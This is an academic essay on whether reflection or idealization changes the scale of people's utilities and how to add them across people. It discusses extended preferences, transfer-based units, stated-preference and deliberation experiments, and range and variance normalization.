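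Harsanyi also proposed a basis for real comparisons. Besides preferring meat to fish, someone might prefer eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Economists call this second kind of preference an extended preference. If an observer's extended preferences cover lotteries and satisfy the vNM conditions, one utility function represents them all and puts Makena's meals and Laurence's on the same scale.

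We can use the same idea to define a change of scale. Suppose an observer chooses between two lotteries. One gives a 1/4 chance of being Ann after reflection and getting A, and a 3/4 chance of being Ann now and getting C. The other gives a 1/4 chance of being Ann after reflection and getting C, and a 3/4 chance of being Ann now and getting A. If the observer is indifferent, a quarter of the utility gap between A and C after reflection must equal three quarters of the gap now, so reflection has tripled the gap.

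The observer can't simply read this off Ann's preferences, because agreeing with every choice she would make still leaves the scale open.

In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014), Matthew Adler objects to Harsanyi's idea of an observer who imagines being in someone else's position, because the other person may have attributes the observer could not possibly acquire. Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences still make sense. A shopper can know that somebody is spilling sugar without realizing that he is the one spilling it, so beliefs can be about one's own place in the world as well as what the world is like. The same is true of preferences, and people often prefer even things they know they can't have.

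A more serious problem is whose extended preferences to use. Harsanyi held that everyone's are fundamentally the same. If genes and upbringing cause one person to prefer adventure and another to prefer a quiet life, we can include those causes in the description of each life, and he thought that everyone would then rank the fully described lives alike. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replied that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. In an example that Greaves and Lederman borrow from Broome's *Extended preferences* (1998), Olga values intellectual achievement and would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's. Neil values a high salary and would rather be the banker. Describing more fully how they came to these values doesn't make them agree.

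Olga might even think so little of banking that she would rather be an academic with a banker's tastes than a banker with the same tastes. Her view of what would be good for someone like Neil then conflicts with Neil's own. Greaves and Lederman show that such conflicts can produce a circle. Suppose that Olga and Neil each prefer outcome X to outcome Y in their own lives, and that everyone would rather be Olga in Y than Neil in X, and Neil in Y than Olga in X. If we respect all these preferences, being Olga in X is better than being Olga in Y, which is better than being Neil in X, which is better than being Neil in Y, which is better than being Olga in X.

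We could avoid the circle by requiring that fully informed, rational people never prefer a worse life to a better one, but then one rational dissenter can block a comparison. If only one such person in a country thinks education makes a life worse, a life with more education is neither better nor worse than an otherwise identical life with less, nor is it exactly as good.

We could instead require that rational people's preferences always match the facts about which lives are better, so that they all agree. Greaves and Lederman object that this is circular: one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and those people are rational partly because they prefer the better life. The requirement would also undermine the individual-first order, in which we idealize each person separately and then add their utilities. Robert's idealized preferences would have to match Sarah's,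 and might have been different if Sarah had never existed.

In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) recommend combining conflicting extended preferences by a rule that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. They note that, by Harsanyi's theorem, an acceptable combination must be a weighted sum of people's extended utilities. So to find Ann's scale this way, we would first need weights for all the people judging it, and their scales are as arbitrary as hers.

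Reflection can also change extended preferences, including Ann's own preferences about which person to become. According to Voorhoeve, if we judge the change by her current extended preferences, we disregard how she would see her interests afterwards, and if we judge it by her later ones, we neglect her present interest in what she will come to want. He suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different outlooks recognize as valuable. Ann's scale would then depend on what A, B and C contain, so a change in her attitudes alone need not affect it.

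### Judgments about whose benefit counts for more

Broome concluded that comparisons need some basis other than preferences. In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, he proposed that they come from our moral judgments. When we decide that a benefit to Ann counts for more than a benefit to Bob, we also decide that Ann's benefit is greater. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had argued in 1971 that we can derive comparisons from everyone's personal rankings together with a social ranking we judge to be fair.

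Health economists use a related method, the person trade-off, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe. We give a neutral state of health the value 0 and a good one the value 1. If putting five people in some intermediate state is as good as putting one person in the good state, the intermediate state has the value 1/5. The method assumes that the value of an outcome is the sum of people's well-being.

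On Broome's view, whether reflection has changed Ann's scale depends on how we rank the options afterwards. If we accept the ranking of lotteries given by the individual-first totals of 30, 23 and 10, we judge that getting A instead of C benefits Ann three times as much as it harms Bob, so her scale has tripled. If we instead accept the ranking given by the group-first totals of 10, 11 and 10, we judge that she gains exactly as much as Bob loses, so her scale is unchanged.

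A designer who agrees with Broome therefore can't choose between the orders by measuring how much Ann's utilities have stretched. The choice is moral, and it determines the scale. This makes "equal weights" easy to satisfy, since we can describe either ranking as an unweighted sum of people's good. But it also rules out the common moral opinion that a smaller benefit to someone badly off can count for more than a larger benefit to someone well off.

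### Strength of feeling

It may seem more natural to look for the scale in Ann's mind. Perhaps she wants A more than she used to, whatever anyone else thinks about dividing things between her and Bob. Greaves and Lederman mention the possibility that strength of desire is a basic fact that we can compare between people. They note that we often make such comparisons, as when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does.

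Older proposals measure pleasure. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth used the just-noticeable difference as his unit, meaning the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can detect. If Ann could detect 10 steps of pleasure between C and A before reflection and 30 afterwards, her scale would have tripled, even though she may only have become better at telling her pleasures apart. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this method automatically assigns more sensitive people a larger gain from the same improvement in their circumstances. They also consider measuring pleasure by hormone levels or the firing rates of neurons. Either measure would rule out the same bodily change doing different amounts of good in different circumstances.

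If any of these standards is right, idealization could change Ann's scale, and we could in principle find out whether it had. In practice, we can't observe an Ann who knows far more than any real person, so we would have to predict her feelings. Different measures could also give opposite results. Long reflection might leave her calmer about A but readier to organize her life around it. Her scale would then shrink if we measured excitement and grow if we measured commitment.

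These magnitudes also need not be proportional to vNM utility, and if they aren't, no single multiplier can convert one into the other. Statistical normalization avoids the need to measure feelings, but it cancels every uniform stretch of the utility scale, including one that reflects a real change in how much Ann cares.

### A transfer that everyone values equally

In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that comparing two people's utilities requires an "outside thing" that both of them can measure, and that we don't seem to have one. Caradonna and Raines propose that a transfer could play this part. A transfer φ turns each state of society *x* into another state φₜ(*x*), which we can think of as *x* with *t* units of some good added. It has to satisfy two conditions:

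φ₀(*x*) = *x* and φₛ(φₜ(*x*)) = φₛ₊ₜ(*x*)

In other words, adding nothing changes nothing, and adding two units and then three is the same as adding five. The good may be an ordinary commodity or something more abstract, such as a proportional increase in every commodity. The definition doesn't refer to anyone's preferences.

The transfer is a unit for person *i*'s utility function if

*u*ᵢ(φₜ(*x*)) = *u*ᵢ(*x*) + *t*

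for every state *x* and every feasible amount *t*. Utilities are interpersonally comparable if the same transfer is a unit for all of them.

In the simplest example, each person's utility is the amount of one good, *m*, plus some function of the amount of another good, *y*:

*u*ᵢ(*m*, *y*) = *m* + *v*ᵢ(*y*)

Economists call such utilities quasilinear. Adding *t* to *m* adds *t* to everyone's utility, however differently people value *y*. Suppose that *v*(*y*) is 4√*y* for Ann and *y* for Bob. Increasing *y* from 1 to 4 then raises Ann's utility by 4 and Bob's by 3, so the increase is worth four extra units of the first good to Ann and three to Bob.

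Once we have chosen a unit, a person's preferences determine their utility function up to a constant. Suppose that *u* and *f*(*u*) represent the same preferences and share a unit. A transfer that raises *u* from *r* to *r* + *t* raises *f*(*u*) from *f*(*r*) to *f*(*r* + *t*), and this must also be an increase of *t*. So *f*(*r* + *t*) = *f*(*r*) + *t*, and *f* only adds a constant. Therefore *u* can't share a unit with a nonlinear transformation of itself, such as its logarithm, or with a multiple such as 3*u*.

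This implies that two people with the same preferences always have equal stakes. If two travellers make all the same choices, we can't say in these units that Cardiff means more to one of them, even if going there is that traveller's lifelong dream. Caradonna and Raines ask when a planner can consistently treat differences in utility as amounts of the same thing, and don't claim to measure what people feel. They prove that if the planner uses only these differences, treats everyone alike, and satisfies strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, then the planner must add people's comparable utilities without further weights.

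### Does the transfer still add the same amount after reflection?

We can extend Caradonna and Raines's definition to idealization, which they don't discuss. Suppose a transfer adds *t* to everyone's present utility. In this sense, reflection preserves people's scales if the same transfer still adds *t* to everyone's idealized utility.

To apply this to Ann and Bob, suppose that both of them also get *m* days of leisure, whichever outcome the group chooses, and that each day currently adds 1 to each person's utility. Here are two ways in which reflection could take Ann from 10, 6 and 0 to 30, 18 and 0 when *m* is 0:

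| Ann's utilities | A | B | C | Days she would give up to get A instead of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 + *m* | 6 + *m* | *m* | 10 |
| If she comes to care more about A and B | 30 + *m* | 18 + *m* | *m* | 30 |
| If all her numbers triple | 30 + 3*m* | 18 + 3*m* | 3*m* | 10 |

If Ann comes to care more about A and B relative to leisure, a day of leisure still adds 1 to her utility, so her scale hasn't changed. Cutting her weight to 1/3 would discard her change of mind. If instead all her utilities triple, a day of leisure adds 3, but she would still give up only 10 days to get A. Her preferences haven't changed, so a weight of 1/3 only restores the common unit.

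So even when a stretch doesn't affect Ann's choices among A, B and C, we can sometimes detect it by offering her something else as well, such as leisure. If her choices about leisure haven't changed either, then by this standard the tripling is only a change of numbers, and it is meaningless to say that *everything* has come to matter more to her.

The two orders can disagree even when reflection preserves scales. If Ann comes to care more about A and B while Bob's utilities stay the same, the totals go from 10, 11 and 10 to 30, 23 and 10, plus 2*m* in each case. The general condition for agreement requires reflection to have the same linear part for everyone, but here it raises the value of A and B relative to leisure only for Ann. The common unit still gives us a reason to keep the weights equal in the individual-first order, since the utilities that add up to 30 and 23 are now in the same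 unit.

Reflection could also leave people without a common unit. A transfer can be a unit only if everyone prefers to have more of it, and if giving someone the same amount in two different states never reverses their preference between those states. If Ann comes to see leisure as a temptation to idleness, leisure can't be the unit. If there is some state from which no change would please everybody, no transfer can be. People whose views move further apart as they reflect may therefore lose a unit they used to share.

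Caradonna and Raines give a test for a common unit that doesn't require searching for a transfer. At each state, we list how fast a person's utility rises with each feature of the state, such as the amount of each good. Under a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when no combination of people's lists, with coefficients that add up to 1, is all zeros. If *g* is Ann's list before all her utilities triple, 3*g* is her list afterwards. Since 1.5 × *g* − 0.5 × 3*g* = 0, her utilities before and after the tripling have no common unit.

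### The choice of unit

There are usually many possible units, and they can lead to different social rankings. Caradonna and Raines show that several familiar rules for combining vNM preferences differ only in which transfer they use. Suppose there are three prizes, $0, $50 and $100. Ann's utilities for them are 0, 0.8 and 1, and Bob's are 0, 0.5 and 1. One transfer moves probability from $0 to $100. It raises both people's expected utilities by the same amount, so we can add their utilities as they are. This rule is called relative utilitarianism.

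We could instead use a transfer of probability from $0 to $50 as the unit. Expressing utilities in this unit means dividing Ann's by 0.8 and Bob's by 0.5, which gives them weights of 1.25 and 2. Any other fixed transfer of probability that everyone welcomes also leads to a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, with weights that depend on the transfer.

A transfer can also multiply the probabilities of all prizes above $0 by the same factor and take the extra probability from $0. Doubling these probabilities doubles everyone's expected utility, so it adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's. Adding the logarithms ranks lotteries the same way as multiplying people's expected gains over the worst prize, a rule known as the Nash social welfare function. If people's preferences are varied enough, the only other common units are mixtures of this kind of transfer and fixed shifts of probability.

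Whether reflection has changed someone's scale can depend on which prize we use to measure it. Suppose Ann's utility for $50 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 after reflection, while her utilities for $0 and $100 stay at 0 and 1. If we measure by chances of $100, her scale has not changed. If we measure by chances of $50, it has, because a given chance of $50 now adds half as much to her expected utility as before. To keep $50 worth one unit, we have to divide her utilities by 0.4 instead of 0.8, which doubles her weight from 1.25 to 2.5.

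Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing a unit takes further economic or moral considerations. They give an example in which money doesn't work as the unit. A planner must choose between two tax changes that raise the same revenue from three households. The planner first measures each household's welfare as the money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be equally well off. The total losses are about 1.55 for one change and 1.31 for the other, but these money measures have no common unit. If the planner instead uses a proportional increase in all goods as the unit, the losses are about 0.65 and 0.88, and the ranking reverses.

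Reflection may also change how people value the unit itself, which is a further difficulty for idealization. Suppose Ann comes to care a third as much about leisure, and as much as before about everything else. Her stake in A triples when measured in days of leisure, just as if she had come to care three times as much about A and B, but stays the same when measured in years of healthy life. To say whether her scale has changed, we first have to decide which of these goods still matters to her as much as it did.

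## What reasons and evidence suggest that reflection changes how strongly people want things?

Philosophers who recommend idealized preferences often describe what reflection does to one desire at a time. Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean rational to desire, and that something is rational for a person to desire if they would desire it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the person draws on the accepted science of the day, other facts that public evidence supports, and logic. They then picture the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, without anyone trying to talk them into any values.

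Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning. Someone who got ill after eating one kind of fish may come to dislike all fish, and may lose the wider dislike by attending to the differences between fish. Facts can also weaken a desire by making vivid the harm it could lead to. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a 20-year-old who wants to start smoking and knows that at 60 they will be terrified of lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. Picturing that fear clearly enough might extinguish the desire.

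It would probably not affect the same person's desire to learn the piano. Brandt counted only information that affects particular desires, as Velleman's summary makes clear. A fact so gloomy that it dulled every desire at once would therefore not qualify. Cognitive psychotherapy is thus a way of changing some desires relative to others, and it would multiply all of a person's desires by the same number only by accident.

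The size of the change also depends on the person's history. Brandt worried that a thorough enough treatment could wear away almost any learned desire, including a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother. He therefore called a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would actually diminish it. Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that what would "actually" happen is still hypothetical if nobody has undergone the treatment. On either view, how far a desire shrinks depends on the person's psychology, and the procedure doesn't ensure that Ann's desires shrink as much as Bob's.

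Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He also wanted to leave spite, envy and other antisocial preferences out of the social sum. He defended both ideas in "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", which Sen and Williams included in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982).

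Correcting errors changes some people's preferences more than others' because some people are more mistaken, and leaving out spite changes only the preferences of spiteful people. Suppose Bob gains 0.4 units of utility from spite for every unit by which Ann falls short of her best outcome. Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0. Bob's are 0, 5 and 10, of which spite accounts for 0, 1.6 and 4, so without it his utilities are 0, 3.4 and 6. Ann has no spite to remove, so the totals change from 10, 11 and 10 to 10, 9.4 and 6, and the group's choice changes from B to A. If a day of leisure is still worth 1 to Bob, the value to him of getting C instead of A has fallen from ten days of leisure to six.

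### Stretching, respacing and response style

These arguments are about what reflection could do, but experiments can measure its actual effects, at least on a small scale. However, a measured change in how strongly people want something can mean three different things.

A *stretch* multiplies all the differences between a person's utilities for the options by one number, and we can detect it only by comparing those options with something else, such as leisure. *Respacing* changes the differences relative to one another, so it changes the person's choices between lotteries. A change of *response style* affects only how the person answers questions. They may choose the ends of a questionnaire's scale more readily, or stop giving answers meant to please the interviewer.

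| Ann | Utilities of A, B and C | Chance of A (otherwise C) she needs to give up B | Days of leisure she would give up to get A instead of C | Her rating of B, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10, 6, 0 | 60% | 10 | 4 |
| After a stretch | 30, 18, 0 | 60% | 30 | 6 |
| After respacing | 10, 9, 0 | 90% | 10 | 6 |
| With a new response style | 10, 6, 0 | 60% | 10 | 6 |

A researcher who only asked Ann to rate B would get the same result in all three cases, but the cases have different consequences for adding utilities. Unequal stretches make the two orders disagree. Respacing also makes them disagree unless everyone shares the same linear change. A new response style shouldn't affect the sum.

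### A night to think about it

To value things that nobody sells yet, economists often describe them to people and ask what they would pay. In 1992 Dale Whittington and colleagues did this for public taps and private water connections in Anambra State, Nigeria. Half of the householders answered during the first visit and half had a night to think. *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) reports that the extra night lowered average willingness to pay by about 37% for public taps and 32% for private connections. A later survey on sanitation in the Philippines also found lower bids after time to think. One in Ghana found no robust effect, only lower bids for sewer connections among people who already had piped water.

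The most detailed experiment of this kind comes from Hue in Vietnam. Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*, interviewed 400 people, each of whom made six choices between a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine and neither. The vaccines differed in price, effectiveness and length of protection. Half of the people chose on the spot, and the other half kept the cards overnight and spent an average of 37 minutes on them. Median willingness to pay was about half as high in the group that had the night. These are the estimates for a cholera vaccine that protects for three years:

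| Effectiveness | Answered at once | Had a night to think |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.92 | −$0.09 |
| 70% | $5.92 | $2.65 |
| 99% | $13.30 | $5.89 |

In the group that answered at once, 26% had been to university, compared with 11% in the group that had a night to think, and better-educated people tended to offer more. But this difference in education can't account for most of the fall, because even university-educated people who had the night to think would pay only about $7 for the 99% effective vaccine.

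Willingness to pay compares a vaccine with money, so the fall shows only that vaccines came to matter less relative to money, not that everything came to matter less. The estimates also don't show a uniform shrinkage among the vaccines. Raising effectiveness from 50% to 70% was worth $4.00 without the night to think and $2.74 with it, a fall of about a third. Raising it from 70% to 99% was worth $7.38 without the night and $3.24 with it, a fall of more than half. Reflection seems to have changed the relative spacing of the vaccines' values, though the figures are differences between group medians, and Cook and colleagues doubt their very low estimates for the least effective vaccines.

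Yea-saying, the tendency to agree to a price because an interviewer is waiting and no money will change hands, could also explain much of the fall. Whittington (2010), in *What Have We Learned from 20 Years of Stated Preference Research*, describes time to think as one of several remedies for it. In a Philippine survey, people who filled in the questionnaire without the interviewer were willing to pay about 50% less than people who answered face to face. If yea-saying explains the whole fall, people wanted the vaccines just as much after a night to think and only stopped exaggerating. But Whittington also suggests that people use the time to talk to their families and think about what else they need to buy, which can give them real reasons to value a vaccine less.

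Results from Hue suggest that the effect depends on what people have already said. People who answered at once could keep their cards and revise their answers overnight, and the number refusing every vaccine fell only from 37 to 34. In an equally large group that had the night to think before answering, 56 people refused every vaccine. Perhaps people stick to answers they have given. If so, idealizing someone who has already taken a position could give a different result from idealizing them beforehand.

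Cook and colleagues later combined the Vietnamese results with similar surveys in India, Bangladesh and Mozambique. Willingness to pay for one's own vaccine fell by an average of 41%, or 36% without the extreme estimate from Vietnam, although not every difference was statistically significant. The falls varied widely, and one estimate for a cholera vaccine in Kolkata was only 12%. In Mozambique, the richest quarter of respondents cut the number of vaccines they would buy for their households by less than others did. In Bangladesh, people with some schooling cut back less than people with none. Most of the other tests found no difference by income or education, so these surveys are only weak evidence that reflection affects some groups more than others.

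### When less random answers look like stronger wants

A designer who estimates utilities from people's choices could also see a stretch where there is none. Economists often assume that choices are partly random, and that the probability of choosing X over Y is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*σ*(*u*(X) − *u*(Y))))

Here *σ* measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher utility. If *u*(X) is 1 more than *u*(Y) and *σ* is 1, the person chooses X about 73% of the time. If *σ* rises to 3, they choose it about 95% of the time. The percentage is the same if *σ* stays at 1 and all their utilities triple, so choices reveal only the product of *σ* and *u*. Economists call *σ* the scale parameter, but it doesn't measure how much a person's interests should count relative to other people's.

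In Hue, the estimated effect of price on people's choices was 62% larger in the group that had a night to think, but Cook and colleagues warn that some or all of this difference could reflect a change in *σ*. The estimates of willingness to pay avoid this problem because they divide one effect by another, which cancels *σ*.

There is good evidence that *σ* rises with reflection. In *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* (2020), Veldwijk, Viberg Johansson and colleagues asked Swedes in their fifties and sixties when they would want to hear about disease risks that a genetic test had incidentally revealed. The 267 people who had a week to think chose more consistently than the 346 who answered immediately. Börger and Cook (2016) state a similar conclusion in their title, *Giving respondents "time to think" reduces response randomness*.

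The Swedish study also found what appears to be respacing. The relative importance of the four features of a result differed between the groups. About a third of those who answered immediately fitted a pattern of preferring to hear about less likely, unpreventable diseases. This pattern did not appear among people who had the week. Dropout could explain part of the difference, since a quarter of those who began the week-long version never returned. Veldwijk and colleagues found no demographic differences between those who returned and those who didn't, but people who come back after a week may well be more careful.

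### More thought without more facts

The closest thing to evidence that reflection stretches utility scales comes from social psychology. In the 1970s Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that merely thinking about something tends to make people's attitudes towards it more extreme. People who had time to think about a likeable partner in an experiment rated that partner more favourably than people who were distracted, and thinking about a dislikeable partner had the opposite effect. Attitudes moved further as the time for thought increased from 30 seconds to three minutes.

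If all of Ann's attitudes moved away from neutral in proportion, she would have stretched her scale. But a rating of a single partner is only one number, and it could rise for any of the three reasons in the table above. The usual explanation for more extreme ratings is that people with more time think of more points that support their initial view. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) offers another explanation, in which people's thoughts about their own thoughts also play a part. A person might give a more extreme rating because they have become surer of their opinion, without being willing to give up any more for what they are rating.

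The effect is also less general than it may seem. A well-known 1979 experiment appeared to show that people who examine mixed evidence end up further apart. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes real polarization, where people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, from cases where people start out neutral and settle on a moderate position. Real polarization occurred but was infrequent.

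Thinking can also move people's attitudes towards the ones they would like to have. In *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change* (2022), Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues gave an interview with a fictitious politician to 324 students in Canada and then to 700 in the United States. The students listed good and bad points about her, and then learned that she either shared or opposed their politics. They reported how they felt about her and how they wished they felt, and reread their lists. Their wishes predicted how their attitudes changed next, although they had learned nothing more about her.

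This matters for proposals like Yudkowsky's, which idealize people partly by making them more like the people they wish they were. Two students could start with the same opinion of the politician, learn the same fact about her and move in opposite directions because one is liberal and the other conservative. The two orders would agree only if the difference between the students' changes didn't depend on what they already wanted.

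Mistaken predictions about feelings provide a better case for a common multiplier. In the 1990s Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how long events will affect their happiness. Academics, for example, expected a tenure decision to affect them for longer than it did. If correcting this error through reflection shrank everyone's stakes in every outcome by the same proportion, the two orders would agree. However, part of the psychologists' explanation is that people overlook how well they will come to terms with bad news. That would make the correction larger for outcomes people dread than for outcomes they hope for. People who mainly want to avoid something would then lose more of their influence on the sum than people who mainly want to gain something.

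### Explaining and justifying political views

Explaining how a policy would work may make people's views on it more moderate. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked 198 Americans to explain, step by step, how policies such as a flat tax or a carbon trading system would work. People's ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 who rated their positions both before and after explaining, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28, or about 9%. In a second experiment with 112 people, explaining how a policy works reduced people's sense of understanding more than listing reasons for their view did.

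Even if explaining a policy moderates people's ratings of it, they may want its results as much as before. Suppose Ann values a policy at 10 if it works and −10 if it backfires. If she is 90% sure it will work, its expected utility is 8. If trying to explain it lowers her confidence to 70%, its expected utility falls to 4, which halves her support without changing how much she values either outcome. This reading fits the data from the first experiment, in which people who were less certain of their positions after explaining also took much less extreme ones.

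The effect has replicated poorly. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and a third experiment, on donations to political groups, with 343. Explaining a policy still made people feel that they understood it less, but it didn't moderate their positions. Justifying a belief strengthened it. FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues in which people took *more* extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. Sloman (2022), a member of the original team, cites a successful replication but accepts that the effect on extremity is "not so robust" as the effect on people's sense of understanding.

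The largest experiment found very little change. In *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, Blumenau (2023) surveyed more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom about six issues. Half of them wrote down their reasons before stating their opinions. On average, writing down reasons did not affect how much people disagreed or how stable their opinions were between two waves of the survey.

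Stability is a correlation, so it would stay the same if everyone's opinions moved proportionally further from neutral. But that shift would have increased the amount of disagreement, which didn't rise. Blumenau's results therefore count against both a general strengthening of opinions and large, haphazard changes in the spacing between them, at least for a few minutes of writing about politics.

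### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organizers ask a sample of citizens for their opinions before and after they read balanced briefing material, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2012) used such polls to test whether discussion gives people's rankings a common structure.

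Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the options along a line so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Ann's and Bob's opposite rankings are both single-peaked on the line A, B, C. A ranking with A first, C second and B last doesn't fit that line. If everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority votes can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

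List and colleagues found that people's rankings were closer to single-peaked after deliberation. According to the journal version of the study, the shift was larger for issues that had received less attention and for people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about the best policy didn't fully explain the shift.

A stretch never changes a ranking, so these results must reflect respacing. They show that serious discussion can change what people prefer and not just how they fill in a form. Changes were also uneven in earlier deliberative polls, where the participants who ended up knowing the most tended to change their views the most. But rankings don't measure how strongly people want things. If Ann came to care three times as much about the whole issue by the end of the weekend, the poll would not have detected it.

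### Could the changes average out?

A large society might not need equal changes. Suppose reflection multiplies each person's utilities by a slope *a*ᵢ, and everyone has equal weight. The average idealized utility of an outcome *x* is then

(1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *ā* · *ū*(*x*) + Cov(*a*, *u*(*x*))

Here *ā* is the average slope and *ū*(*x*) is the average present utility of *x*. The covariance is positive if people who like *x* more than average also tend to have larger slopes. If the covariance is the same for every outcome, the two orders give the same ranking, however much the slopes vary.

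Suppose there are 100 people like Ann and 100 like Bob, and reflection triples the utilities of half the people in each group and leaves the rest unchanged. The average slope is 2 in both groups, so every total doubles and B still wins. If slopes are unrelated to what people want, differences in slope have a negligible effect on the average in a population of millions. This is the best reason to think the disagreement between the orders would be small in practice.

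Now suppose that reflection triples the utilities of 75 of the people like Ann but only 25 of those like Bob. The average slopes are 2.5 and 1.5, and the average utilities of A, B and C are 12.5, 11.25 and 7.5, so A wins. A larger population with the same proportions would give the same result. The outcome therefore depends on whether people who want different things also change by different amounts.

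That seems likely for many real choices. People who know little about an issue have more to learn, and they may also want something different from those who know a lot. People who have a large stake in the issue and have already thought hard about it may differ from others in the same two ways. But Blumenau found no important differences between groups of voters, and most tests in the vaccine surveys found none between richer and poorer or more and less educated people. The effects of brief reflection may therefore nearly average out, at least across the groups compared. Averaging still doesn't help if everyone changes in the same nonlinear way, as when squaring everybody's utilities made both Ann and Bob keener to gamble.

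None of these experiments measured the covariance, and most could not have, because they compared different groups of people and never observed an individual's slope. A better experiment would randomly assign people to reflect or to wait, and question everyone before and after. It would need at least three outcomes per person, with lotteries to measure the spacing between them. To detect a stretch, it would also need a good whose value reflection does not change, such as days of leisure. If people also rated a few things they had no reason to reconsider, any change in those ratings would indicate a new response style, and repeated choices would show how consistently each person answers. The researchers could then check whether people who initially favoured A changed more than those who favoured C.

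### From one night to a long idealization

We would learn only a little about extreme idealization from even a very good experiment of this kind. The people in these studies thought for a few minutes, a night, a week or a weekend, and a proposal like Yudkowsky's goes far beyond that. We can't simply extend the trend to longer reflection. If people value a vaccine less after a night because they have remembered their other expenses, a second night may make no difference. But cognitive psychotherapy works by repetition, so its effects could build up for a long time.

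The experiments also mostly concern opinions that people hold lightly. *Confronting Core Issues* (2025) raises this problem for research on polarization, since people may defend and harden only attitudes that are deep, stable and personally important. *Factual Knowledge Can Reduce Attitude Polarization* (2025), which includes questions about gun control, suggests in its title that facts can bring opposing attitudes closer together even on a divisive subject. Religious commitments, family loyalty and the wish to have children probably matter more to a sum of idealized utilities than the price of a vaccine does, but nobody has measured what long reflection would do to their strength.

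## How do range and variance normalization put people on a common scale?

Adding idealized utilities requires choosing a scale for each person. Normalization sets each scale using only features of that person's own utility function, so it doesn't need a good, such as leisure, that everyone values in the same way.

Range normalization sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1:

*r*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − min *u*ᵢ) / (max *u*ᵢ − min *u*ᵢ)

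Variance normalization gives everyone's utilities the same spread. It needs a probability measure over the options, which determines how much each option counts towards the average. If *m*ᵢ is person *i*'s average utility under this measure, and the variance *s*ᵢ² is the average of (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *m*ᵢ)², then

*z*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *m*ᵢ) / *s*ᵢ

Statisticians call *s*ᵢ the standard deviation. Subtracting a constant from someone's utilities doesn't affect the group's ranking, so only the divisors matter. Range normalization amounts to giving each person a weight of one over their range, and variance normalization to giving them a weight of one over their standard deviation. If A, B and C count equally, Ann and Bob's utilities become:

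| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, range | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob, range | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Sum, range** | **1** | **1.1** | **1** |
| Ann, variance | 1.136 | 0.162 | −1.298 |
| Bob, variance | −1.225 | 0 | 1.225 |
| **Sum, variance** | **−0.089** | **0.162** | **−0.073** |

B wins under both rules. Ann and Bob both have a range of 10, so range normalization gives them equal weights. Ann's standard deviation is 4.11 and Bob's is 4.08, so variance normalization gives Ann slightly less weight and ranks C just above A. If reflection triples Ann's utilities and we normalize afterwards, her range and standard deviation also triple, so the table stays the same.

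### Chances of the best outcome

Ann's normalized utility of 0.6 for B means that she is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Range normalization therefore measures each person's utilities as chances of getting their best outcome instead of their worst, and treats a given increase in that chance as equally important for everyone.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) turn this idea into an axiom. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by the difference in these chances. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the social ranking must rank the two lotteries equally. Ann prefers A to C and Bob prefers C to A, each with a strength of 1, so the group must be indifferent between A and C. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group ranks lotteries by a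 weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's normalized utilities, and A and C tie only if the weights are equal.

The same reasoning works for any number of people, as long as each person has a preference between at least one pair of lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between. It also gives equal weights in every profile without a condition linking different profiles. D'Aspremont and Mongin doubted in 1998 that this was possible. It is possible here because the axiom already contains a comparison between people.

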